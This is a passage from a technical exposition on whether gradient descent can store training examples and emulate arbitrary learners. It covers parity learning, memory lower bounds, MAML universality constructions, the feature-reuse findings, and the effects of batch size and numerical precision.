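Abbe and Sandon's own parity network stores examples until their inputs span the whole input space. It then writes each test input as a sum of stored inputs and returns the sum of their labels, without ever identifying the secret subset. In the example above, the test input is 100 in ordinary bits, which is the sum of 011 and 111 modulo 2. Their labels are 1 and 0, so the network correctly predicts 1, or −1 in the other code.

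The same kind of network could also solve the equations during training. Each row below is an equation, with the coefficients of c₁, c₂ and c₃ before the bar and the label after it.

| New example | Memory after the step |
|---|---|
| 011 \| 1 | 011 \| 1 |
| 110 \| 1 | 101 \| 0 and 011 \| 1 |
| 111 \| 0 | 100 \| 1, 010 \| 0 and 001 \| 1 |

At each step, the circuits use the stored equations to simplify the new one, then use the new one to simplify the stored ones. After the third example, the memory contains the solution, c = (1, 0, 1). The network can then discard everything else, and each prediction takes only d multiplications of single bits and a sum.

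For parity, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Goel and colleagues | Abbe and Sandon |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | (m + 1)(d + 1) weights | d(d + 1) bits and a small counter, plus spare units |
| Learning done in a training step | None, only copying | Checking one example against those in memory, or solving one equation |
| Learning done for a prediction | The whole elimination | Combining stored labels, or none if the equations are already solved |
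| Built in | A rule table that works for any m and d | Circuits for one particular d |

Updating the memory during training looks better in every row except the last. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each input length needs a new circuit, and the circuit's size grows with the algorithm's running time. A Turing machine's rule table stays the same size however long the machine runs. Goel and colleagues wanted the network to find its own learner, which requires the learner to have a short description.

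Storing raw examples also helps a network tolerate small errors in its weights. Each time Abbe and Sandon's first network flips a bit, any such errors on that path are likely to grow. Their second network tolerates these errors because it writes to each memory unit at most once. Like Goel and colleagues' network, it stores every example in full and does all of the learning at the end. For T examples of d bits, it has 2dT memory units, one for each possible value of each bit.

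### Training as a general-purpose computer

Abbe and Sandon's main theorem applies to any family of problems, including parity, that some algorithm can learn with accuracy α in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. For each such family, the theorem guarantees a network of polynomial size that reaches accuracy α − o(1) after polynomially many steps of SGD, where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer.

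A designer can construct the network in polynomial time, and its starting weights don't depend on which function from the family it has to learn. Each example comes with two extra random bits, one for guessing the label and one for algorithms that need randomness. The result first appeared in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, a December 2018 preprint with a rather different emphasis.

Abbe and Sandon remark that training such a network and then evaluating it once can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm with a yes-or-no answer, so the data don't have to be examples of anything. For instance, each data point could describe a road between two towns, and the test input could name two towns. The network would then output whether a route connects them. SGD would be loading the map into memory, and the process wouldn't resemble learning from examples.

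The theorem is less surprising than "deep learning can learn anything learnable" might suggest, because the starting weights already contain the learning algorithm and SGD only provides a way of writing to memory. Abbe and Sandon say that in practice there may be "no reason to use" their network in place of the algorithm it imitates.

They conclude from the theorem that anyone who wants to prove that SGD can't learn a certain class of functions has to restrict the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure. Without such restrictions, the claim is false for every efficiently learnable class.

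### How much memory parity needs

Both parity networks use memory on the order of d² bits or more. Some problems need much less memory because a small summary of the examples is enough. For the upright rectangle, that summary is four numbers.

Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that no such summary exists for parity. Any learner with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs a number of random examples exponential in d. A learner that tries one candidate subset after another uses little more than d bits of memory but needs exponentially many examples.

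The partly solved equations in the table above come fairly close to Raz's bound. After k equations, the first k columns form a fixed pattern of ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the learner doesn't have to store them. This leaves k(d − k) coefficients, at most d²/4. For d = 784, that maximum is about 154,000 bits, reached at the halfway point, compared with about 615,000 for the unsolved examples. Raz's lower bound is about 24,600.

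To see where the d² comes from, suppose the learner's memory can only record equations about the secret subset. To reach a memory state that records a particular set of d/5 independent equations, the learner needs many of its random examples to fit those equations, and each such fit is exponentially unlikely. The probability of reaching that state is therefore about 2 to the power of −d², up to a constant in the exponent.

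The learner needs a number of possible states exponential in d² to have a reasonable chance of reaching any state with that much information. Recording which state it is in takes on the order of d² bits. Most of Raz's proof shows that learners with other kinds of memory can't do much better.

The bound means that no learner can keep its memory small throughout learning. Once the learner has solved the equations, it can discard all the examples and record the subset in d bits.

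Raz's theorem assumes that the learner can't go back to an example it hasn't stored. SGD on a stream of new examples meets this assumption because only the weights carry over from one step to the next, so Abbe and Sandon apply the bound to networks. If each weight has on the order of log d bits, a network with far fewer than d²/log d weights can't learn parities from polynomially many examples, even though a network of that size can represent them. They also construct a network of size d² with about log d layers that can learn them.

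With d = 784 and 32 bits per weight, this lower limit on size only rules out networks with fewer than about 770 weights, less than one per input bit, so it hardly constrains networks of realistic size. Ordinary networks that fail to learn parities have plenty of room for the necessary information, but standard training doesn't use that room to store the examples or the equations.

Learning can also fail if the network writes too little to memory at each step. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* shows that SGD needs exponentially many steps to learn parities if it changes far fewer than d/log d weights at each step, again with about log d bits per weight. This holds for any network of polynomial size, so a large memory doesn't help if the network can record only a small part of each example.

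Ordinary training goes through the same data many times, but rereading the examples can't always make up for a small memory. Garg, Raz and Tal found that a learner with much less than d^1.5 bits of memory still needs a number of examples exponential in √d, even if it sees the data twice. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) later gave tight bounds for any fixed number of passes.

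*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) extends the one-pass result from parities to low-degree polynomials. Earlier work had covered parities in which the secret subset is small.

### Computing the weights of another network

A network can also run the learner during training and end up with ordinary trained weights. In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) starts with any primary network and any algorithm that computes good weights for it from the training data, such as a global search or a method designed for one problem. Welper then adds extra layers so that gradient descent on the extended network reproduces the algorithm's result. After training, the extended network gives exactly the same outputs as the primary network with the weights the algorithm chose.

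The first gradient step copies the labels into weights, since the added layers have no other access to them. Each label has its own weight, so a single gradient over the whole training set can copy all the labels without mixing them. This step also sets two switches, which disconnect the primary network from the output and connect a simulated Turing machine.

From then on, each gradient step carries out one step of the machine, which runs the chosen algorithm on the training data. When the machine halts, a final gradient step resets the switches, and the primary network reads its weights from the machine's tape. In Goel and colleagues' network, by contrast, the machine advances from layer to layer within one forward pass.

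Welper makes gradient descent follow the machine's rules by representing each state of the machine as a corner of a simplex, which generalises a triangle to any number of corners. Some of the network's weights give a position in the simplex. Welper shapes the loss around each corner so that the steepest way down leads to the corner for the machine's next state. This requires a variant of gradient descent that moves from corner to corner, and operations that block the gradient in chosen places.

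If the loss must never rise during training, the simplex needs a separate corner for every possible content of the tape. For a machine with two tapes of 100 cells each, the bound on the width of the added layers exceeds 2²⁰⁰. Welper calls this version questionable, because a network of that size could simply store the right answer for every possible training set.

If the loss is allowed to rise as well as fall, the tape can have its own weights outside the simplex. For a machine with 20 states and the same two tapes, the bound then drops to 480 units plus a number proportional to the amount of label data. The loss curve is no more informative than the flat one in Goel and colleagues' construction. Both networks are of manageable size only because their gradient steps don't have to steadily reduce the loss.

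Welper's network learns once, during training. The number of gradient steps is one more than the number of machine steps, and predictions then require no elimination, search or stored examples. However, training produces a single set of weights, so a different learner would need a new training run.

Welper, too, describes the construction as "not intended for practical computations". It is meant to show what methods that prepare a network for gradient descent could achieve in the ideal case. Welper's main example of such methods is meta-learning, in particular MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task.

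## Storing a whole task with a single gradient step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) in 2017 for tasks that come with only a few examples. Meta-training uses many small tasks, each with a training set D and a test set D′. For each task, the method takes a gradient step on D from the starting weights θ, then measures the loss of the updated network on D′. It looks for the starting weights that make this second loss small across all the tasks:

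minimise Σ L(D′, θ − η∇L(D, θ)) over θ.

The gradient step on D is the inner loop, and the search for θ is the outer loop. A new task needs only the inner loop, which can take one step or several.

Other meta-learners take a whole dataset and a new input and return a prediction. A recurrent network can represent any such function. MAML looks more limited because it learns only the starting point for gradient descent. Finn and Levine (2018), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, asked whether this restricts what it can learn to do.

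They proved that it doesn't, if the network is deep enough. With the right starting weights, one ordinary gradient step on K examples, followed by a forward pass on a new input x′, can approximate any continuous function of the examples and x′ that ignores the order of the examples. That covers almost any learner A(S)(x′). This network stores the whole training set in a single gradient step, while Goel and colleagues' network needs one per example.

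### One term per layer

A gradient step on one example adds an outer product, −ηeφ(x)ᵀ, to a weight matrix, where φ(x) is the layer's input and e is the error signal. For a new input x′, this update changes the layer's output only by a multiple of e, so the change can carry very little information about x.

Finn and Levine therefore put N linear layers in a row. This would normally be pointless, since the product of N matrices is just another matrix. But a gradient step changes all N of them, and each change adds its own term to the product. Let Pᵢ be the product of the matrices to the left of Wᵢ in W₁W₂…W_N, and Qᵢ the product of those to its right. The gradient for Wᵢ is Pᵢᵀeφ(x)ᵀQᵢᵀ, so the step changes the output for x′ by

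−η Σᵢ PᵢPᵢᵀe · kᵢ(x, x′), where kᵢ(x, x′) = Qᵢφ(x) · Qᵢφ(x′),

plus terms in η² and higher powers. Each kᵢ is a kernel, a number that measures how similar two inputs are in some respect. The designer can choose a different kernel for each layer, because each Wᵢ can undo one product and apply the next.

To keep the input and the label apart, the construction divides each layer into three channels:

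- The input channel carries the features of x or x′.
- The label channel is 0 until the gradient step.
- The bias channel carries one extra trainable number, b, which also starts at 0.

At first, the weights don't connect the channels to one another, so the label channel is 0 when the training example passes through, and the network outputs 0. Backpropagation then sends the label into the label and bias channels, but not into the input channel. The outer product of this signal with the features of x creates new weights from the input channel to the label channel. The features of x′ then produce values in the label channel.

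The step also moves b away from 0, which changes how the early layers encode their input and lets the network treat a new input x′ differently from an old input x. Without this change, every kernel would be symmetric, and the network couldn't distinguish this pair from the same pair with the roles swapped.

After the step, the label channel contains −η Σᵢ Aᵢe(y)kᵢ(x, x′), where e(y) is a linear function of the label and Aᵢ is the label channel's part of PᵢPᵢᵀ. This is a sum of label vectors weighted by kernels. A final network h computes the prediction from this sum.

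Finn and Levine assume a small learning rate so they can ignore the terms in η², but these terms are zero in their construction. Every new weight leads out of the input channel and none leads back into it, so a signal can't pass through two new weights.

### Four slots for one example

Since h can approximate any continuous function, the label channel only has to contain a complete description of x, y and x′. Finn and Levine divide the possible inputs into bins and use one layer for each combination of a bin for x and a bin for x′. With two bins for each, there are four such layers, and the label channel has four slots:

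| | x′ in bin 0 | x′ in bin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x in bin 0 | Slot 0 | Slot 2 |
| x in bin 1 | Slot 1 | Slot 3 |

Suppose x is in bin 1 and x′ is in bin 0. The early layers encode each input's bin as four numbers. The first two are for inputs before the gradient step and the last two are for inputs after it, so x becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and x′ becomes (0, 0, 1, 0).

In the layer for slot 1, Qᵢ turns these into (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose dot product is 1. In each of the other three layers, it turns at least one of them into zeros, so the kernel is 0. (This leaves out a tiny amount that Finn and Levine add to keep the matrices invertible.)

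The error signal contains four copies of the label, and the layer for slot 1 keeps only the copy in that slot. With a squared-error loss, a label of 5 and η = 0.01, the label channel contains (0, 0.05, 0, 0). The position of the nonzero entry gives the bins of x and x′, and dividing the entry's value by η gives the label.

The gradient step stores the example in the weights before the new input x′ arrives. It changes the layers for slots 1 and 3, which both correspond to x in bin 1, and barely changes the other two. The new input then determines which of the two changed layers contributes to the label channel.

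### Several examples at once

With K examples, the step uses the average of K gradients, so each slot adds up the labels of the examples in its bin. Suppose the labels are one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so a cat is (1, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). If x′ is in bin 0, two cats in bin 1 and a dog in bin 0 put (2, 0) in slot 1 and (0, 1) in slot 0, both multiplied by η/3. From these counts, h can compute which labels occurred in each bin and how often, but not the order of the examples.

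This rules out learners that depend on the order of the data, such as SGD with one example per step. It makes no difference to nearest neighbours or Gaussian elimination.

Counts work only for labels from a fixed list. If two examples in the same bin have the numerical labels 2 and 4, the slot contains the same total as it would for 1 and 5. For numerical labels, Finn and Levine therefore assume that no two examples have the same input.

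Unlike Goel and colleagues' memory layer, this construction can take a batch of examples, because where it stores each example depends on the example's input instead of when it arrives. Examples in different bins therefore don't interfere.

### The price in layers

If x and x′ each have J bins, the construction needs J² layers, plus two that do no useful work. Three-bit parity has eight possible inputs, so it needs 64 layers plus those two. Twenty-bit parity has about a million possible inputs and would need about a trillion layers. The label channel also needs a slot for every pair of bins.

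Finn and Levine call this proof "simple though inefficient" and expect that a much more efficient one could start from the sum of kernels. They also place no limit on the size of h, which must do all of the learner's computation. Both theorems show that a network can imitate any learner, but Goel and colleagues also show that imitating an efficient learner takes only polynomial resources.

Huisman (2024), in *Understanding deep meta-learning*, points out that the theorem doesn't cover a network of a given depth. Huisman compares MAML with the meta-learner LSTM, which learns its own update rule as well as its starting weights. At any depth, the LSTM can imitate MAML by learning plain gradient descent. MAML still does better on standard image tasks, so meta-training doesn't always find a good learner that the model can represent.

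### Losses that preserve the label

The label reaches the weights only through the gradient of the loss, so that gradient must determine the label. Finn and Levine require the gradient at an output of 0 to be an invertible linear function of the label. Squared error meets this requirement because its gradient there is −y for a label y.

The absolute error |ŷ − y| doesn't qualify, because its gradient only gives the direction of the error. Labels of 2 and 7 both give −1, so the step would store them identically. Finn and Levine exclude the hinge loss for the same reason, and the Huber loss because its gradient is constant for large errors. The restriction matters when labels have many possible values. If the only labels are +1 and −1, the direction is enough to identify the label, and both the absolute error and the hinge loss have the gradient −y at 0.

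Finn and Levine also allow cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. At an output of 0, its gradient is c − y, where every entry of c is one divided by the number of classes. This works for a single one-hot label, but in their proof that the gradient is invertible, they overlook that the entries of c − y always add up to 0. With two classes, the gradients are (−½, ½) and (½, −½), so one example of each class in the same bin would cancel and leave the slot empty.

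The bias has the same problem. If a task has the same number of examples of every class, as few-shot benchmarks usually do, the gradients cancel and b stays at 0. The network then can't detect that the update has happened. Adding one output for a class that never occurs would solve both problems, because its gradient is always positive and gives the number of examples.

### Extra steps and extra depth

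Finn and Levine also tested ordinary networks trained with MAML instead of the network in the proof. In one experiment, each task was to fit a sine curve from five points. Meta-training used amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and five inner gradient steps. Taking more steps at test time improved the fit further, especially on curves outside the training range.

On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, a MAML network kept its test accuracy through 100 gradient steps, even though it was meta-trained with only five. A randomly initialised network also learned its 20 training examples perfectly but did very badly on new ones.

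MAML also did better than two recurrent meta-learners, SNAIL and MetaNet, on tasks outside the training range, such as those with larger amplitudes or sheared characters, although all three performed about equally well within it. This suggests that gradient descent is a sensible default for unfamiliar tasks, but it is weak evidence about storage, since a network that kept no individual examples could show the same pattern.

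In the experiment closest to the theorem, a network had to learn a cubic polynomial from 40 points in one gradient step. Finn and Levine varied the depth from one to five hidden layers while keeping the number of weights at about 40,000. MAML did better with more depth. A network that received the polynomial's coefficients as input needed only one hidden layer, so the extra depth helped MAML learn the polynomial rather than represent it.

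The networks with one hidden layer were smaller than the others. Finn and Levine used only 250 hidden units, which gives far fewer than 40,000 weights, because the full-sized version trained poorly. The comparison among two to five layers is therefore more reliable.

Depth can also help for a simpler reason than providing more terms to store examples in. *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (Arnold, Iqbal and Sha, 2019) studies tasks where the right answer is ŷ = tx. The tasks differ only in the slope t, which averages 0. The best starting point for a model with one weight, ŷ = cx, is c = 0. One gradient step moves it to c = ηt, which is wrong unless the step size η is 1.

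A model with two weights, ŷ = abx, can represent exactly the same lines, but MAML can start it at a = 1/√η and b = 0. The step adds ηat to b, which makes b = √η · t. It leaves a unchanged because a's gradient is multiplied by b, which starts at zero, so a only rescales the gradient for b. The new slope is ab = t, so the model is exactly right after one step, whatever the learning rate.

Arnold and colleagues found the same benefit on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, where adding two linear layers to a network with four convolutional layers raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 74.4%. They concluded that the upper layers of a deep network control how gradient steps change the lower ones. The polynomial results fit this explanation and Finn and Levine's equally well.

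### What trained MAML networks change

If trained networks used the construction's method, a gradient step would have to make important changes in many layers. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) on MiniImageNet, where each task is to distinguish five new classes of photographs from one or five examples per class. After normal MAML training, they froze all four convolutional layers at test time, so the inner loop could change only the last layer.

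ANIL (almost no inner loop) restricts the inner loop to the last layer during meta-training as well as at test time. At test time, NIL (no inner loop) removes the last layer and makes no updates. It compares the features of a new image with those of the labelled examples and adds up the examples' labels, weighted by similarity.

| | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 46.9% | 63.1% |
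| MAML with convolutional layers frozen at test time | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing the convolutional layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points at most. Their outputs also hardly changed in the inner loop, with similarity scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the last layer. Raghu and colleagues concluded that MAML mostly works by feature reuse. The outer loop learns features that suit all the tasks, and the inner loop only attaches the new labels to them.

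So the gradient step mostly writes to a single linear layer, which mixes the examples together. With five examples of each of five classes, it adds 25 outer products to a matrix with five rows. The updated matrix can be enough to recognise the classes, but a different learner couldn't recover the 25 examples from it. NIL does about as well by keeping the examples outside the weights and using a soft form of nearest neighbours.

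Raghu and colleagues noted that they had mainly studied standard benchmarks. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) argued that the result depends on these benchmarks. They designed benchmarks of regression tasks that differ mainly in the functions computed by the early layers, so that no fixed set of features would suit them all. On a scale where 0 means no change, MAML's features changed by more than 0.12 on each of more than 16 such benchmarks, compared with about 0.1 on MiniImageNet.

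The change was 0.36 with 200 training tasks and 0.44 with an unlimited supply. The second figure comes from sine curves instead of the new tasks, and the error ranges overlap, so the difference isn't good evidence that more tasks lead to more change. There is better evidence for the main result, that the same algorithm changes its features more when the tasks require it.

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) changed the algorithm instead. It does the reverse of ANIL, freezing the last layer in the inner loop and updating all the others. With five examples per class, BOIL reached 66.5% accuracy on MiniImageNet, compared with 61.8% for MAML in the same experiments. On a benchmark of car models, BOIL reached 75.2% and MAML 53.2%.

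BOIL also did better when the domain changed. After meta-training on cars, it classified birds from one example per class with 34.8% accuracy, compared with 29.6% for MAML and 20% for guessing. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings favoured BOIL, but say that it still did better when they tuned each method separately. Their results show that meta-training can produce networks that learn by changing their features, but not that ordinary MAML does so or that the changed layers contain recoverable examples.

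Feature reuse may also explain why MAML can do badly on unfamiliar tasks. In *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023) compared it with plain fine-tuning, which trains a network on all the available classes and then retrains only the last layer for each new task. MAML tends to do better on tasks like those in its training, but fine-tuning can do better on different ones. The researchers found that fine-tuning had learned more diverse features, which gave it a wider range to use on unfamiliar tasks.

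Finn and Levine's finding that MAML performs better than recurrent meta-learners on unfamiliar tasks doesn't always hold either. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, cites a reinforcement-learning comparison in which MAML scored about −500 on such tasks and memory-based methods scored about −100. The review also repeats the finding that MAML's early layers barely change.

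Recent work has mostly accepted feature reuse and responded to it in different ways. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) proposes networks that adapt more readily to a new task. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) removes the inner loop and adjusts the network according to a description of the task in words, so there is no gradient step at test time that could store examples.

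### Local learning rules

A network can store a task in its weights without backpropagation. *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2020) extended Finn and Levine's theorem to local learning rules, which change a weight based only on its current value and the activity of the two units it connects. Neuroscientists consider such rules more plausible for the brain than backpropagation. The simplest is Hebb's rule, which increases a weight by the product of the two activities. For a whole layer, this update is again an outer product.

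In Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's construction, separate feedback connections carry the label to each layer and set the layer's output activity. Hebb's rule then adds the outer product of the label signal and the layer's input to the layer's weights. As in Finn and Levine's proof, each pair of bins has its own layer, and the final network reads a table of counts. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also proved the theorem for Oja's rule, which adds a decay term to stop the weights from growing without limit.

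Their network receives its examples one at a time. Finn and Levine's construction couldn't do this because the first gradient step moves the bias and switches the network to prediction, so the next example would no longer be stored correctly. With separate feedback connections, the label signal doesn't depend on the network's current output, so the updates add up as long as each one is small. The order of the examples is still lost.

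Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar caution that results of this kind have a "tenuous relationship with a method's practical utility", but they also trained networks with local rules. On a task with ten sine curves, the local rule had a mean squared error of 0.05 when it could change only the last layer and 0.0005 when it could change the last three. Gradient descent in three layers did about as well, at 0.0006. When the curves came one after another instead of mixed together, the local rule had a much lower error (0.0016 in two layers) than gradient descent (0.069 in three).

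On MiniImageNet, letting the last two layers change instead of only the last one reduced the error rate from 48.2% to 42.5%, for both the local rule and gradient descent. So changing more than the last layer can help even on the benchmark where Raghu and colleagues found mostly feature reuse, at least when the examples arrive one at a time.

The networks that learned in several layers had less useful features at the start. When Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar froze those features and trained only a new last layer, the networks did worse than ones designed for feature reuse. They also started with weights optimised for feature reuse and allowed more layers to change, but further meta-training did not improve performance. Good starting weights for learning in many layers seem to differ from those for reusing features, so a network that MAML has trained for feature reuse may be a poor place to look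 for stored examples.

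## How batches, rounding and noise spoil the store

Goel and colleagues' memory layer only works if each gradient comes from a single example. Practical training usually averages the gradients of dozens to thousands of examples before each update, which mixes the examples together. It also computes that average with limited precision, and the rounding can remove the small differences that a later computation would need to separate the examples.

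### Two parity examples in one batch

The first two examples of the earlier parity problem were (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1), both with label −1. Training on them one at a time fills two rows of 3W with (−1, +1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, −1, −1). Training on them in a batch of two averages their gradients, so row 1 becomes (0, +1, 0, −1).

A different batch, with inputs (−1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1), again both with label −1, would leave the same row. Stored separately, these examples would give the rows (+1, +1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, −1), which have the same average as the first batch's rows. The true subset, {1, 3}, fits only the first batch and {1, 2, 3} fits only the second, so a learner that has only the average can't rule out either subset.

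The zeros also break the gradient gate, which treats any cell holding exactly 0 as blank. So the next update would go to row 1 again in columns 1 and 3, but to row 2 in columns 2 and 4.

Larger batches lose more information. If the batch contains all eight possible inputs, every entry of the row is 0. Every entry would also be 0 if the secret subset were {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3} instead, so all four subsets produce the same weights.

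### Why averages hide a parity

A network could average something more informative than the label times each input, but no query can test many candidate subsets at once. For instance, the average of y·x₁x₃ over all inputs is 1 if the secret subset is {1, 3} and 0 for any other subset, so it tests only that one candidate.

This follows from Bessel's inequality. If a query q(x, y) has values between −1 and 1, and we subtract its average when the labels are coin flips from its average under each of the 2ᵈ parities, the squares of the differences add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a difference larger than τ.

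With d = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001, one query can distinguish at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ subsets from coin flips. The learner may get the same answer for all the others, so it would need about 10²⁴ queries to cover every subset. A much finer tolerance isn't practical, because estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, as Zhao explains. A tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 2²⁰⁰ examples.

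Gaussian elimination needs the exact bits of individual examples, and Abbe and Sandon point out that SGD on single examples provides them. When the gradient is averaged over the whole distribution, the contributions of different examples mostly cancel, and an exponentially small amount of noise can hide what remains.

### How much noise the store can tolerate

Abbe and Sandon also proved that storing examples doesn't require exact arithmetic. Their noise-tolerant network still works if each step adds an error of up to 1/(d²t) to every weight, where t is the number of examples. Over t steps, these errors add up to at most 1/d², too little to change how the network reads a stored bit.

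For d = 100 and t = 1,000, the formula allows an error of 10⁻⁷ per step and 10⁻⁴ in total. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the constants in the proof require inputs of more than 10²³ bits.

A reviewer of Abbe and Sandon's paper asked how SGD could learn parities efficiently when it seems to be a statistical query (SQ) algorithm, and SQ algorithms can't. Both methods work with an inexact average, but the error in an SQ answer may have nothing to do with the data. The gradient from a single example differs from the average because of that example's particular bits, and this difference, which looks like noise, is the information that the network stores.

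### A lower bound for large batches

If each step instead averages over a large batch of new examples, Abbe and Sandon's lower bound on the error applies to every architecture and all starting weights. The bound depends on cross-predictability and junk flow.

Cross-predictability measures how well one function from a class predicts another. For two functions F and F′ drawn at random from the class, with labels of ±1, it is

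CP∞ = E_{F,F′} (E_X F(X)F′(X))².

The inner average is 0 for two different parities, because they agree on exactly half of all inputs, and 1 if both draws give the same parity, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵈ. The cross-predictability of parities is therefore 2⁻ᵈ. If the inner average covers only a batch of b random inputs, chance agreement raises the cross-predictability to 1/b + (1 − 1/b)CP∞.

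Junk flow measures how much the gradients would move the weights if the labels were meaningless. It is the sum, over all T steps, of the typical size of the update when the labels are coin flips:

JF = Σₜ (E‖Gₜ‖²)^½,

where Gₜ is the gradient at step t, with its entries capped, times the learning rate. It depends on the network and its starting weights, but not on the function that the network has to learn.

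Suppose that each step also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Then

P(error) ≥ ½ − (JF/σ) · (1/b + CP∞)^¼.

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on labels chosen by coin flip. If the functions in the class barely predict one another, the two gradients are nearly the same at every step, and the noise hides most of the difference. A quantity called the junk flow limits how much the differences can add up over the whole run. Since a network trained on coin flips is right half the time, one trained on the real labels can't do much better.

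For parities, Abbe and Sandon give a sharper version of the bound for averages over the whole distribution, with a square root in place of the fourth root. For example, if a network with a million weights is trained on 100-bit parities for 10,000 steps, and no entry of an update is above 1, the junk flow is at most 10⁷. With σ = 10⁻⁶, the error is then at least 49.1%, hardly better than guessing.

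The bound is much weaker for finite batches because of the term 1/b. Even if the junk flow were only 100 times σ, a batch would need a trillion examples before the bound guaranteed an error of 40%. With a batch of one, the bound rules out learning only if the noise exceeds the entire junk flow, so it doesn't conflict with Abbe and Sandon's emulation of any efficient learner.

### Batch size and precision

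Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that the effect of a batch depends on how finely the computer rounds the gradient. In their model, each step takes b new examples, clips every entry of their gradients to between −1 and 1, averages them, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ. For networks of polynomial size and polynomially many steps, they proved that:

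- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can simulate any efficient learner that works from examples.
- If b is well above log(d)/ρ², SGD is no stronger than SQ learning.
- For any batch size, SGD can simulate any efficient SQ learner, provided ρ is small enough for the learner's tolerance.

The two thresholds reflect two effects of the batch on the average. Replacing one example changes an average of zeros and ones by up to 1/b, so a rounding step much smaller than 1/b preserves the effect of every example. The average over a random batch typically differs from the average over the full distribution by about 1/√b. If the rounding step is much larger than 1/√b, the network gets no more information from the batch than an SQ learner would from the distribution.

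Between the thresholds, the rounded gradient can still contain information about the particular batch, but the extraction method no longer works. Abbe and colleagues leave open what SGD can learn in this range.

A batch of 1,000 needs ρ below 1/8,000, which takes 13 bits because 2¹³ = 8,192. With 8 bits, ρ is 1/256 and the batch has to be smaller than 32. The constants in the proof give an upper threshold of 128 ln(4Tp/δ)/ρ², where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and δ the allowed loss of accuracy. The last column below assumes 100,000 steps, a billion weights and δ = 0.01.

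| Bits of precision | SGD can simulate any efficient learner for batches below | SGD is provably no stronger than SQ for batches above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 million |
| 8 | 32 | 320 million |
| 13 | 1,024 | 330 billion |
| 16 | 8,192 | 21 trillion |

At 8 bits, most batch sizes used in practice fall in the gap, where neither theorem applies. Better constants might narrow the gap, but even without any constants or logarithms, it would extend from 256 to 65,536.

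### Recovering one example from batch averages

To simulate a learner that needs individual examples, the network first has to extract them from the averages. Abbe and colleagues treat each example as a string of d + 1 bits, starting with the label. For a given prefix, the network measures what fraction of the batch starts with it and, for each later position, what fraction starts with it and also has a 1 there.

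The exact answers are all multiples of 1/b, so rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact counts as long as the errors are smaller than 1/(2b).

The procedure starts with an empty prefix and uses a new batch for each round of queries:

- If no example matches the prefix, it tries again with another batch.
- If exactly one example matches, the counts for the later positions are all 0 or 1, and they give the rest of the example.
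- If several examples match, it adds a 0 or a 1 to the prefix, with probabilities proportional to how many of the matching examples continue each way.

Suppose the secret subset is again {1, 3}, now in ordinary bits, and the batch size is four. The first batch contains 110, 011 and 100 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. The procedure therefore chooses 1 as the first bit of the prefix with probability ¾. Suppose it chooses 1.

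The second batch contains 001 with label 1, and 000, 101 and 010 with label 0. Only one example now matches the prefix. The fractions of the batch that have label 1 and a one in positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and ¼, so the example is 001 with label 1. If rounding had turned the ¼ into 0.3, the procedure would still have recovered the correct count, but an error of more than ⅛ could have changed the count to 0 or 2.

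The extracted example has the same distribution as a fresh random one, and extracting one example of d bits takes at most 10(d + 1) batches on average. This is still very wasteful, because extracting 110 examples of 100 bits could take about 111,000 batches, or 111 million examples if each batch contains 1,000.

The network gets its answers from ordinary gradient steps. Let Φ(x) be a list of yes-or-no answers about x, and let the network output 1 − Φ(x) · w. The weights w start at 0, so the output is initially 1 for every input and only the examples with label 0 have an error. One gradient step sets w to the sum of their Φ(x), divided by b. For examples with label 1, the network starts from an output of 0 instead.

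Each round of queries has its own weights, and a form of gradient gate protects the weights of the other rounds. Converting queries to gradients requires a precision four times finer than the tolerance, so the condition 1/(2b) becomes 1/(8b).

A gradient has one entry for each weight, so a single step can answer many queries about the same batch. This is essential because a learner limited to one yes-or-no query per batch can't match every learner that works from examples, even if the answers are exact. Abbe and colleagues cite Yang for this result.

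### Using the whole training set at every step

Full-batch gradient descent averages over the same m training examples at every step. Abbe and colleagues proved that it can also simulate any efficient learner that uses m examples, if ρ is below 1/(8m). Extraction is simpler because the examples don't change. The network can split them by their first bit, then split each group by the next bit, and so on. This procedure is deterministic and recovers the whole training set with at most m(d + 1) queries.

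The condition requires 19 bits of precision for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. With 8 bits, the guarantee covers at most 31 examples in total. SGD with batches of 31 new examples can simulate a learner with the same 8 bits, however many examples the learner needs, because the precision SGD needs depends only on the batch size.

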